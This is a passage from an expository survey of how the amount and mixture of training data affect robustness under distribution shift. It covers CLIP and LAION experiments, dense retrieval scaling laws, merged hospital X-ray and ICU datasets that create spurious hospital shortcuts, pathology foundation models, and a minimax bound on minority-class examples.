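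The mathematical model assumes that the trained classifier's average direction is the same for any number of examples. It therefore doesn't provide independent evidence that dataset size leaves robustness unchanged, since a neural network might rely on different features as its training set grows. The experiments were also small by the standards of web data, as most of the training sets had at most 15 million pairs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the results should extend to larger datasets, partly because small and large CLIP models follow similar linear trends.

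Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones. Averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources gave about the same line as training one model on the mixture, so developers can estimate the effect of adding a source before paying for a full training run. They also prove that, in the mathematical model, filtering a noisy source with a more robust model improves the slope. This may help explain why LAION works well, since its creators used a CLIP model to discard images that matched their captions poorly.

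In a later benchmark, *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also changed the mixture of training data without changing its total size, but for forecasting instead of classification. They trained five neural network designs to predict eight kinds of physical system, such as waves and fluid-like flows, and compared a training set of mostly simple conditions with one of mostly complex conditions. The complex set reduced average error from 0.240 to 0.224 in the conditions that appeared in training, and from 0.436 to 0.424 when the system changed faster or slower than in any training example.

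Although the models became more accurate under that shift, the average ratio of their error under it to their error in familiar conditions rose from 4.33 to 4.98. These figures average the ratios for individual models and systems, some of which had very small errors in familiar conditions, so they are larger than the ratio of the average errors. A classifier can likewise improve on both tests while the gap between them widens. The benefit was also uneven, since the complex training set increased error by about 8% in some slow, simple conditions compared with a balanced one.

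### Photographs and renditions

The 2022 experiments did not explain why models trained on web data do well on drawings and paintings. Varied photographs may teach a model more general features, or the web data may include many drawings and paintings, so that these are no longer new to the model. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to separate these two explanations in their 2024 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

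An earlier study led by Mayilvahanan in 2023 found exact or near copies of images from many shifted test sets in CLIP's training data. It removed the images most similar to the test sets from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, and models trained on the rest still performed well. This seemed to rule out overlap with the test sets as the explanation for their performance, but removing a near copy of a test sketch leaves other sketches in the training set. The 2024 study found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than ten million, were renditions, which include sketches, paintings and graphics.

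For the new experiment, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained models to sort the rest into photographs and renditions. They wanted 98% of the images in each group to be correctly sorted, so they set a strict threshold and discarded the many images that fell below it. This left 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, called LAION-Rendition. They also cleaned the test sets, because several of the rendition sets contained photographs.

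They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equal numbers of images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

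Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. The last 13 million photographs had therefore added very little accuracy, even on other photographs.

The random sample supports the same explanation. Between 8% and 14% of its images, or about 5 to 8 million, were renditions, and many others had some features of both kinds. The model trained on it scored almost as well on renditions as the one trained on the mixture with 13 million. A modest share of renditions in a web collection seems to provide most of the benefit.

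Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. On most rendition test sets, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on equally large random samples of LAION. On photographic test sets, their accuracy was about the same or higher. These ratios hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images.

Extra photographs can improve accuracy on renditions even when the ratio stays constant. If a model trained on random web images improves with more data, a model trained on photographs must improve too for the ratio to stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues separately added renditions to photograph collections of different sizes. Models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so the photographs had helped. But a small number of renditions helped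 more than a much larger number of photographs.

These results suggest that much of the apparent generalisation from larger datasets comes from their coverage of the test distribution. A larger web collection contains more of almost everything, including sketches, and a model trained on it does better on sketches partly because its training data includes so many. Coverage may also help explain why models with more training data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in the survey of 194 models. For a shift that the web hardly covers, collecting more web data would probably help much less.

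Photographs and renditions are only one pair of image types, and they are unusually easy to tell apart, so the results may not apply to changes such as a new camera or a different country. The largest training set was also about a seventh the size of the one OpenAI used for CLIP, and the results could differ at greater scale.

### When more pre-training data helps

Developers often pre-train a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Researchers can therefore vary the amount of general data while keeping the task data fixed. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* and found that the amount of pre-training data affected robustness more than anything else they varied.

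The task was iWildCam, in which a classifier identifies 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras. The fine-tuning set had about 130,000 images. The in-distribution test used the same cameras on different days, and the out-of-distribution test used cameras in other places. The scores gave rare and common species equal weight.

Ramanujan and colleagues pre-trained models on images from either ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They compared random subsets of between 5,000 and 150,000 images, and the full ImageNet set. More pre-training images gave higher effective robustness. With 5,000 images, the fine-tuned models were about as robust as models with no pre-training. With 25,000 images, less than a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, they were clearly more robust.

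The detail of the pre-training labels also mattered, but less. Ramanujan and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 categories into broader ones without removing any images.

| Pre-training categories | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest |
| 232 | Slightly lower |
| 85 or 37 | About the same as with 232 |
| 17 | Noticeably lower |
| 5 | Lower, but still well above no pre-training |

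Several kinds of variety in the data made no noticeable difference to robustness when the number of images stayed the same. With 60,000 images, having four times as many categories made models no more robust than having four times as many images in each category. Drawing each broad category from fewer subcategories did not reduce robustness. Models pre-trained on ImageNet's inanimate objects were about as robust at identifying animals as models pre-trained on its animals, although the animal-trained models scored slightly higher overall.

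The pre-training images needed to look reasonably natural. Computer-generated fractal patterns helped much less than the same number of photographs. With 150,000 images, realistic pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked about as well as photographs, but with about a million they did slightly worse.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Fang and colleagues, who attributed robustness to the training distribution and not to the size of the training set, but the experiments added different kinds of data. Fang and colleagues relied on random-subset experiments, in which the extra images came from the same distribution as the in-distribution test set. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the iWildCam images fixed and added images from elsewhere. ImageNet is a new source for the animal task, and a larger sample of it has more influence on the final model. More data from a new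 source can therefore raise effective robustness even if more data from the original source does not.

The benefit also appears to level off. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam, including some that OpenAI had pre-trained on 400 million images. These fell on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so the much larger dataset brought no visible gain in effective robustness. However, the CLIP models also differed in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quantity.

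The choice of task may be the most important limit on these results. Ramanujan and colleagues chose iWildCam because earlier work had found an unusually large benefit from pre-training there. On fMoW, a dataset of satellite images, models with and without pre-training follow the same line after fine-tuning. In tests of shifts between photographs, drawings and other image styles, pre-training changed the line for some pairs of styles but not others. Ramanujan and colleagues say they don't know what distinguishes the tasks on which pre-training helps.

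### A scaling law for text search

More training data also improved results under a shift in a study of text search. In dense retrieval, a neural network converts queries and passages to lists of numbers, and the search system ranks passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained such models on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages. Every model trained for 10,000 steps, so those with more data did not train for longer.

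For English, the training pairs came from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. Liu and colleagues used more MS MARCO searches to measure what they call effectiveness, which is ordinary in-distribution performance. To measure out-of-distribution robustness, they used BEIR, a set of 18 search datasets covering nine kinds of task. They also trained and tested models in Chinese. In both languages, test loss followed a power law:

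L = (D / N)^η + δ,

where N is the number of training pairs and D, η and δ are constants fitted to the results. Lower loss is better. The constant δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and the exponent η determines how quickly the rest disappears. With η = 0.8, for example, each doubling of the data removes about 43% of the loss above δ. In English, the law accounted for 99.8% of the variation in loss on both the ordinary and the shifted tests.

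Liu and colleagues conclude that extra data improves out-of-distribution robustness more than effectiveness, while a larger model does more for effectiveness. They later fitted a joint law for data and model size. In this version, robustness is the average of performance on BEIR and performance against adversarial passages, in which an attacker swaps words for synonyms to push a passage up the rankings. With P for the number of model parameters, the law is

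L = [(M / P)^(μ/η) + D / N]^η + δ.

| | M | D | μ | η | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2,110 | 2,990 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Effectiveness | 34,700 | 2,140 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.04 |

The losses that the law predicts are more informative than the exponent η alone, because the other constants also differ. The exponent is lower for robustness, which by itself would suggest that robustness benefits less from data. The predicted losses for the largest English model, with 82 million parameters, are as follows.

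| | Loss with 30,000 pairs | Loss with 480,000 pairs | Reduction | Reduction as a share of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 21% |
| Effectiveness | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 38% |

On this combined measure, extra data reduces the robustness loss more than the effectiveness loss in absolute terms, but less in proportional terms.

Neither comparison shows an increase in effective robustness, because in-distribution performance also improved and the models may have moved up a fixed line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution performance. Lower loss on unfamiliar datasets is still useful to someone building a search system.

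Further gains also require much more data and larger models. Liu and colleagues extrapolate from their fits to a leading retrieval model with 7 billion parameters. They estimate that improving both its robustness and its effectiveness by 10% would require ten times as much training data and a model with about 175 billion parameters. This is a very rough guide, because the largest model used in the fits had fewer than 90 million parameters.

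### Examples of each concept

*No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data* (2024) looks at quantity in a different way, by relating the accuracy of models that link images with text to the number of times each concept appears in their training data. The relationship is log-linear, which means that equal gains in accuracy require the number of examples to be multiplied by the same factor each time. It has the form

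accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(number of examples of the concept).

Suppose a model recognises a concept 20% of the time after 100 examples, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points.

| Examples of the concept | Accuracy | Extra examples needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | – |
| 1,000 | 30% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

The relationship cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Frequent concepts may also be easier to recognise for other reasons, so adding examples of one concept might not improve accuracy on that concept at the rate seen across concepts.

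If the relationship does hold for added examples, how one collects them matters a great deal. Suppose the concept with 100 examples belongs to a collection of 400 million images. Getting 900 more examples by expanding the whole collection tenfold from the same sources would mean adding 3.6 billion images, while searching for the concept directly would mean adding only the 900.

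## Experiments that add data from a second hospital

Medical datasets are often small, and adding records from another hospital is an obvious way to enlarge them. The added records can lower accuracy for some patients, even when both hospitals will use the classifier. In that case the records come from the test distribution, so they should be the most useful kind of extra data.

### Merging chest X-ray datasets

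Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, ran the largest test of this with four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), NIH (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). They treated each collection as one hospital and used nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, any of the seven, and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another of the same design on those images plus a second hospital's. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels give 108 comparisons.

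Compton and colleagues then tested both classifiers on new patients from both hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, those with and without the condition at each hospital, and compared the classifiers' worst-group accuracy.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons. That is a high failure rate, given that the classifier trained on one hospital had never seen an image from the other. The extra data almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but it seldom helped with pneumonia and often lowered worst-group accuracy considerably.

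Merging makes the training set larger and adds images from a different place. To separate these two changes, Compton and colleagues randomly discarded images from each merged set until it was the same size as the original, then repeated the comparisons. Worst-group accuracy now fell in 51% of cases. The larger size had therefore helped somewhat, since fewer cases improved without it. But about half the cases still improved, probably because the second hospital's images made the training set more varied and more like the test data. The control puts merging at a slight disadvantage, because it replaces some of the first hospital's images, which an actual merger would keep.

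### How merging creates a spurious correlation

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to differences in how common a disease is at each hospital. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26.01% of CheXpert images and 1.23% of PadChest images. Merging the two datasets gives roughly these numbers:

| | CheXpert | PadChest | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with edema | 49,900 | 1,200 | 51,200 |
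| Images without edema | 142,100 | 98,800 | 240,800 |
| Prevalence | 26.0% | 1.2% | 17.5% |

CheXpert supplies about 98% of the edema cases but 59% of the other images. A classifier that can recognise which hospital an image came from can therefore use that to predict edema. This shortcut isn't available in either dataset alone, because all the images in each dataset came from the same hospital.

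As in the earlier pneumonia example, suppose an X-ray shows signs that are 20 times as likely with edema as without it. The chance of edema is then 88% at CheXpert's prevalence and 20% at PadChest's. A classifier trained only on CheXpert has learned the higher prevalence, so if the signs look the same at both hospitals, it will predict edema for a PadChest patient with those signs. If a classifier trained on both datasets can tell which images are from PadChest, it can apply the lower prevalence to them. It will then miss edema in PadChest patients with those signs, so adding PadChest images has made it worse at finding edema at that hospital.

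By contrast, a classifier trained only on PadChest would miss such patients at both hospitals, and adding CheXpert would help it find the ones at CheXpert. The experiments mostly fit this account. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added dataset relative to the original, the more harm the addition did. Adding NIH or PadChest, where most of the seven diseases are less common, lowered worst-group accuracy in 28 of 54 cases, while adding MIMIC or CheXpert lowered it in 19 of 54.

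Using the hospital in this way can raise average accuracy, since about 80% of the PadChest patients with these signs would not have edema. Compton and colleagues note that a 2018 X-ray study led by John Zech found that merging two sources improved average accuracy on a test set drawn from both. The harm to PadChest's edema patients would still show up in worst-group accuracy. Knowing the hospital also doesn't help tell sick from healthy patients within one hospital, and relying on it becomes risky if prevalence changes.

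### Evidence that the classifiers used the hospital

To check this explanation, Compton and colleagues divided patients using a rule that calls everyone at the high-prevalence hospital sick and everyone at the other healthy. The shortcut group contains the patients this rule gets right, and the leftover group contains those it gets wrong. For edema, the shortcut group is CheXpert patients with edema and PadChest patients without it, and the leftover group is CheXpert patients without edema and PadChest patients with it. A classifier that begins to rely on the hospital should improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group. There is no obvious reason for a classifier that has only learned more about the disease to get worse on either.

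Of the 47 cases where merging lowered worst-group accuracy, 37 showed this pattern. In 44 of the 47, the worst of the four original groups was part of the leftover group. The count of 44 is weaker evidence, because the leftover group always includes sick patients at the low-prevalence hospital, who may be the hardest to classify anyway.

Compton and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal representations of networks trained to detect disease, even for hospitals the network had never seen. The same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy on disease. When they trained a network to recognise the source directly, it could tell MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 × 8 pixels.

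Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how readily a classifier diagnoses disease, which is a weakness of the experiment. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, so the typical classifier was wrong about most patients in its worst group. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the score at which the classifier reports disease, so some of the harm from merging might be easy to correct.

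*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) addresses this objection by measuring performance with the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original training data came from NLBSD, a mammography dataset, and the added data were all abnormal images from two outside datasets.

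| Training data | AUC on NLBSD images |
|---|---|
| NLBSD only | 0.737 |
| NLBSD and abnormal images from CMMD | 0.644 |
| NLBSD and abnormal images from DDSM | 0.640 |
| NLBSD and abnormal images from both | 0.620 |

The fall in AUC means that the classifier had become worse at telling abnormal NLBSD images from normal ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Lowering its score for every NLBSD image by the same amount would have left their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. But this is an extreme case, because every added image was abnormal. The classifier could label these images correctly just by recognising that they came from an outside source, so it had little need to learn anything else from them.

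### Balancing the merged data

If differences in prevalence cause the problem, removing them should help. Compton and colleagues kept every image from the hospital where the condition was more common, and undersampled the other hospital's images without the condition until the prevalence matched. For edema, this means keeping all 1,230 PadChest images that show it and only about 3,500 of the 98,800 that don't. The merged set has 2.5% more images than CheXpert alone.

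In 45 of the 47 cases where merging had done harm, balancing gave higher worst-group accuracy than merging without balancing. But the balanced set beat training on one hospital in only 33 of the 47, so in the other 14 it would have been better not to add the second hospital.

When merging had already helped, balancing was much less reliable. It lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of those 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful images. Compton and colleagues tested this by holding the training set size fixed, so that balancing didn't reduce the amount of data. Balancing then did harm in 16% of all cases, down from about a quarter. It helped most when the two hospitals had very different prevalences, which is also when the shortcut is most predictive.

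Compton and colleagues cite the result of Chatterji and colleagues as a reason to undersample. That result is for groups undersampled to equal size, but Compton and colleagues equalize only the prevalences. In the edema example, the balanced set still has about 50,000 edema images from CheXpert and 1,230 from PadChest. The failures of balancing are therefore not direct evidence against undersampling to equal group sizes, although both methods discard data.

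The loss of data doesn't explain every failure, since balancing sometimes did harm even when the total size of the training set was fixed. Compton and colleagues take another explanation from a 2022 paper by Aahlad Puli and colleagues. Balancing makes the hospital and the diagnosis independent across the whole training set, but the two can still be related among images that look alike.

Suppose that disease adds one unit of brightness to an X-ray, hospital A's scanner adds another, and hospital B's scanner adds none. Half the patients at each hospital are sick.

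| | Healthy | Sick |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | 2 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 1 |

An image with a brightness of 1 shows either a healthy patient at A or a sick patient at B. If nothing else in the image identifies the hospital, the classifier must give both the same answer and will misclassify one group. Balancing can't fix this, because the data are already balanced. If the image did identify the hospital, the classifier could correct for the scanner and classify every patient correctly.

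The theory therefore predicts that balancing will fail more often when the hospital is harder to recognise. Consistent with this, Compton and colleagues found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital could be identified from the representations of networks trained on that label with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the other labels. This is weak evidence because it comes from one label out of nine. Compton and colleagues also did not test importance weighting.

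### Choosing which hospital to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) asked how a hospital should choose among several possible partners. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using eICU, a database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. They took 1,500 training records and 400 test records from each of the 12 largest hospitals. Unlike Compton and colleagues, they tested each model only at the original hospital, so the added data always came from a different distribution.

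Adding records from hospital 443 to the training data raised the AUC of a logistic regression model by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Shen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the benefit of a larger sample and the harm from a greater difference between training and test data.

Estimating a hospital's death rate is a simpler problem with the same trade-off. In another invented example, the true rate is 10% at our hospital and 7% at a second one. We can use only our own records or pool them with an equal number from the second hospital. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate.

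| Our own records | Error using only our own | Error after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,500 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

Pooling moves the estimate 1.5 points towards the second hospital's rate, however many records there are. With 100 records, the reduction in random error outweighs this shift, but with 1,500 the random error is already small, and pooling doubles the total error.

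Shen and colleagues also give a condition under which adding a source moves the training data further from the test data. Let δ be a measure of how far a distribution is from the test distribution, where 0 means identical. Their result covers a family of such measures called f-divergences, which have the property that a mixture is never further from the test distribution than the weighted average of its sources. Let c be the amount by which it is closer. If a new source k supplies nₖ of the n records, adding it increases the distance, or at best leaves it unchanged, whenever

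δ(source k) − c · n/nₖ ≥ δ(merged data).

If c is zero, the condition is simply that the new source is further from the test data than the merged set is. A positive c makes the condition harder to meet, because sources that differ from the test hospital in opposite ways can partly cancel each other out. A greater distance raises a theoretical upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself, so the condition can't show whether a particular merger will do harm.

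They propose a score that a hospital can compute before training the full model. It comes from a simple classifier trained to predict whether a record, including its outcome, came from the candidate hospital or the test hospital. The score is the average probability, across the candidate hospital's records, that the classifier assigns to the candidate hospital. It is about 0.5 when the two hospitals are indistinguishable and close to 1 when they are very different. The rule is to add the hospitals with the lowest scores.

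The score has a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital is used at another. It therefore explains about 9% of the variation, which is weak but better than the alternatives based on patients' age, sex, race or mortality, none of which had a significant correlation. The test is also indirect, because the rule is meant to predict the effect of adding a hospital to existing data. That effect had a correlation of 0.47 with the change in AUC between hospitals.

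Shen and colleagues tested the complete rule at two hospitals. These are the results for logistic regression at hospital 199:

| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three furthest hospitals | 0.826 |

The order matches the rule's prediction, and the closest three also did best at hospital 443. However, the differences are small given that each test set has 400 patients and perhaps 20 to 40 deaths. The type of model also mattered, since with a neural network even the three furthest hospitals slightly improved predictions at hospital 443.

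The rule did not reliably improve accuracy on the worst subgroup. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small subgroups made these figures unstable.

*Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives some further support for choosing similar data. In its experiments on outlining structures in medical images, performance peaked at the stages where the added images differed less from the original ones. Any such rule can be hard to apply, because a hospital may need to choose a partner before it can see the partner's records. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) addresses this problem.

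### Later studies of pooled hospital data

Larger studies of intensive-care records support the idea that outside data matters most when a hospital has little of its own. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used nine databases covering 400,000 patients and varied the number of records available from the target hospital. A model trained only on outside data worked best when there were very few local records, and refitting that model to the local records worked best when there were more. Once local records were plentiful, the outside data added nothing. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports a similar pattern across three health systems and 12 prediction tasks. Pooling brought only modest gains when each system already had its full local dataset.

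Added data can still lower accuracy for some groups when it raises accuracy overall. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added 1,000 records from a second source to 1,000 from the target hospital. At one hospital, every possible addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but lowered it for patients of other races. At another, overall accuracy rose while accuracy for Black patients and those of other races sometimes fell sharply.

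How hospitals record their data also affects the result. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) pooled seven intensive-care datasets that used different coding systems and languages. Models that read the records as text gained more consistently than models that used the codes. Text may let a model recognise the same treatment or test under different codes. If so, some of the harm from merging comes from incompatible records rather than differences between patients.

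Pooling data may not help a hospital that has contributed no training data. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five network designs to detect glaucoma in eye photographs and tested them on a dataset they had not seen. The average AUC was 0.695 for networks trained on two datasets and 0.702 for those trained on one. Varying the colours of the training images more strongly raised the single-dataset figure to 0.754, so differences in cameras or image processing were probably part of the problem. The datasets were small, with 485 to 705 images each, and because glaucoma prevalence ranged from 26% to 56%, pooling could also have introduced the shortcut that Compton and colleagues describe.

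### Pathology foundation models

A pathology foundation model learns general features from a very large collection of tissue images, often from many hospitals, and developers then build classifiers on those features. These models can therefore help test whether varied training data teaches a model to ignore the hospital. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features, then divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. The ratio was above 1 for only one model, Virchow2, at 1.2. For Phikon-v2 it was 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from that model's features with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type.

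These features also affected the diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for mistakes. They used two cancers with equal numbers of slides from all five centres, so by chance about a fifth of the misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The centre therefore caused errors even in data where it could not predict the diagnosis, which supports the view that balancing is not always enough. A classifier that learned which features to ignore might do better than the nearest-neighbour method.

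*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) likewise describes these models as lacking robustness to technical variation despite their large and diverse training sets. Still, the most robust model in de Jong and colleagues' test had a very large training set of 3.1 million slides. That count comes from *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, which compared models on diagnostic and prognostic tasks. Correlations between the models' performance and the size or diversity of their training data ranged from 0.29 to 0.74, but most were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that diversity outweighs volume, but the two significant correlations hardly support this because they were nearly equal, at 0.73 for the number of patients and 0.74 for the variety of tissue sites, both on tasks about the appearance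 of tissue.

A small amount of the right variation may be more useful. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several of the foundation models performed fairly well under these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Varied staining is most likely to help when each stain appears with every diagnosis, because the classifier then can't use the stain as a shortcut.

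## A proof that minority examples limit accuracy when class proportions shift

Compton and colleagues discarded about 95,000 PadChest images to balance the edema data, and a method that kept those images might have learned something from them. Chatterji and colleagues examine how much any method could gain from surplus majority examples under label shift. They prove a limit on accuracy that depends on the number of minority examples, n_min, but not on the number of majority examples, n_maj. They also prove that a simple classifier trained after undersampling reaches this limit, up to a constant factor.

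### The problem and how to score it

Each input x is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled blood-test result. The label is +1 for the majority class and −1 for the minority class. The probability densities P₁ and P₋₁ give the relative frequency of each input within the majority and minority classes, respectively. The training set contains n_maj independent draws from P₁ and n_min from P₋₁, while the test data contain equal numbers of both classes. Each training example's group is available to the learner because the label defines the group.

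The only restriction on the densities is that they must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that they can't change faster than the input does:

|P(x) − P(x′)| ≤ |x − x′| for any two inputs x and x′.

This makes the problem nonparametric, because no fixed list of numbers can describe every density that meets the condition. A parametric version might assume that both densities are bell curves, leaving only their means and widths to estimate. In the nonparametric version, each example provides information mainly about nearby inputs.

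For example, let P₁(x) = 0.5 + x and P₋₁(x) = 1.5 − x. High inputs are then more common in the majority class and low inputs in the minority class. The best rule is to predict the minority class below 0.5 and the majority class above it. The classes overlap so much that even this rule is wrong 37.5% of the time on balanced test data. Excess risk leaves out this unavoidable error:

excess risk = expected test error of the trained classifier − test error of the best possible classifier.

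The expectation is over random training sets. A classifier that always predicts the majority class has 50% error on the balanced test, so its excess risk here is 12.5 percentage points.

Excess risk on a single problem is a poor way to judge an algorithm. An "algorithm" that ignores the training data and always predicts the minority class below 0.5 has zero excess risk in this example. If the two densities are swapped, its error becomes 62.5% and its excess risk 25 points. Minimax excess risk rules out such lucky guesses by judging each algorithm on the problem where it does worst:

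minimax excess risk = minimum over algorithms of (maximum over problems of excess risk).

The problems are all the pairs of densities that meet the Lipschitz condition. With a slope limit of 1, no two densities on this interval can be further apart than the pair in the example, so even the best classifier is wrong at least 37.5% of the time on every one of these problems. A looser slope limit would allow better-separated classes and would change the constants in the results below but not the exponents.

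### The lower bound

Chatterji and colleagues prove that

minimax excess risk ≥ 1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3)).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of majority examples, so raising n_maj from 10,000 to 10 million leaves it unchanged. Raising n_min from 1,000 to 8,000 halves the bound, because the cube root of n_min rises from 10 to 20.

With 1,000 minority examples, the bound is only 1/6,000, or about 0.017 percentage points, an error too small to notice in practice. The rate, n_min^(−1/3), is more important because it limits how fast the worst-case error can shrink as minority examples are added.

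The bound applies to every algorithm that works from the training set alone, including importance weighting. Even unlimited majority data can't remove it. If the learner knew P₁ exactly, the best label at x would still depend on whether P₋₁(x) is higher or lower than P₁(x), and only minority examples carry information about P₋₁.

### Problems that majority examples cannot solve

The proof makes this intuition precise by building a family of problems that are hard to tell apart. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into K bins of equal width. In each bin, the density of each class independently takes one of three shapes, with equal probability. It can be flat at 1, it can have a "bump" that dips slightly below 1 in the left half and rises slightly above 1 in the right half, or it can have the mirror image of that bump. In bin j,

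P(x) = 1 + v · φ(x − (j − ½)/K), with v = 0, 1 or −1.

The function φ rises with slope 1 from zero at the centre of the bin to a height of 1/(4K), then returns to zero at the right-hand edge. In the left half it has the same shape upside down. A slope of 1 is the steepest the Lipschitz condition allows. The dip cancels the rise, so the total probability remains 1. With K = 10, the densities stay between 0.975 and 1.025.

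There are nine equally likely combinations of shapes in each bin.

| Shapes in the bin | Combinations | Examples that help to find the better label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority flat, minority not flat | 2 | Minority only |
| Minority flat, majority not flat | 2 | Majority only |
| One class has the bump, the other its mirror image | 2 | Both |
| Both classes have the same shape | 3 | None, since both labels are equally good |

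The proof relies on the first row. If the minority density has the bump, the minority label is better in the right half of the bin and the majority label is better in the left half. The mirror image of the bump reverses this. The majority density is flat in both cases, so majority examples have the same distribution in both, and it is impossible to distinguish the two problems from majority examples alone, however many there are.

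Minority examples can distinguish the two minority densities, but it takes many of them. The KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an average example gives for the true distribution over an alternative, is at most 1/(3K³) for these densities. The cube appears because only about one minority example in K falls in the bin, and the average evidence from those that do is proportional to the square of the bump's height, which is proportional to 1/K. Evidence from independent examples adds up, so n_min of them give at most n_min/(3K³) on average.

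With 1,000 minority examples and 10 bins, about 100 fall in each bin. The bump makes the expected count in the right half of a bin 1.25 higher than in the left, and the mirror image makes it 1.25 lower. The standard deviation of this difference is about 10, so the counts are very weak evidence of which shape is present.

A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, turns the limit on evidence into a limit on accuracy. If the two shapes are equally likely beforehand, any method of choosing between them is wrong with probability at least ¼ · exp(−n_min/(3K³)). The lower bound is then the product of four quantities:

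- the number of bins, K;
- the probability that a bin is of the type in the first row, 2/9;
- the excess risk from reversing the labels in one such bin, 1/(16K²);
- the probability of choosing the wrong shape, at least ¼ · exp(−n_min/(3K³)).

This gives an average excess risk of at least

(1/(288K)) · exp(−n_min/(3K³)).

The calculation leaves out mistakes in the other types of bin. An algorithm's worst result can't be better than its average over the family, so the expression is also a lower bound on the minimax excess risk.

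The number of bins, K, can be chosen to make the bound as large as possible. Adding bins makes the bumps smaller, so they are harder to detect from the minority examples, but mistakes about them also add less error. The best choice is K = n_min^(1/3), which gives a bound of about 1/(402 · n_min^(1/3)). K must be a whole number, and rounding it up lowers the constant, so the final bound uses 1/600 to allow for this. Chatterji and colleagues slightly understate the effect of rounding when n_min is 2 or 9, but the final bound holds in those cases too.

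### A simple classifier that matches the rate

A lower bound could be much too optimistic about what is achievable. To rule this out, Chatterji and colleagues analyse a simple classifier, the undersampled binning estimator:

1. Undersample the majority class, which leaves n_min examples of each class.
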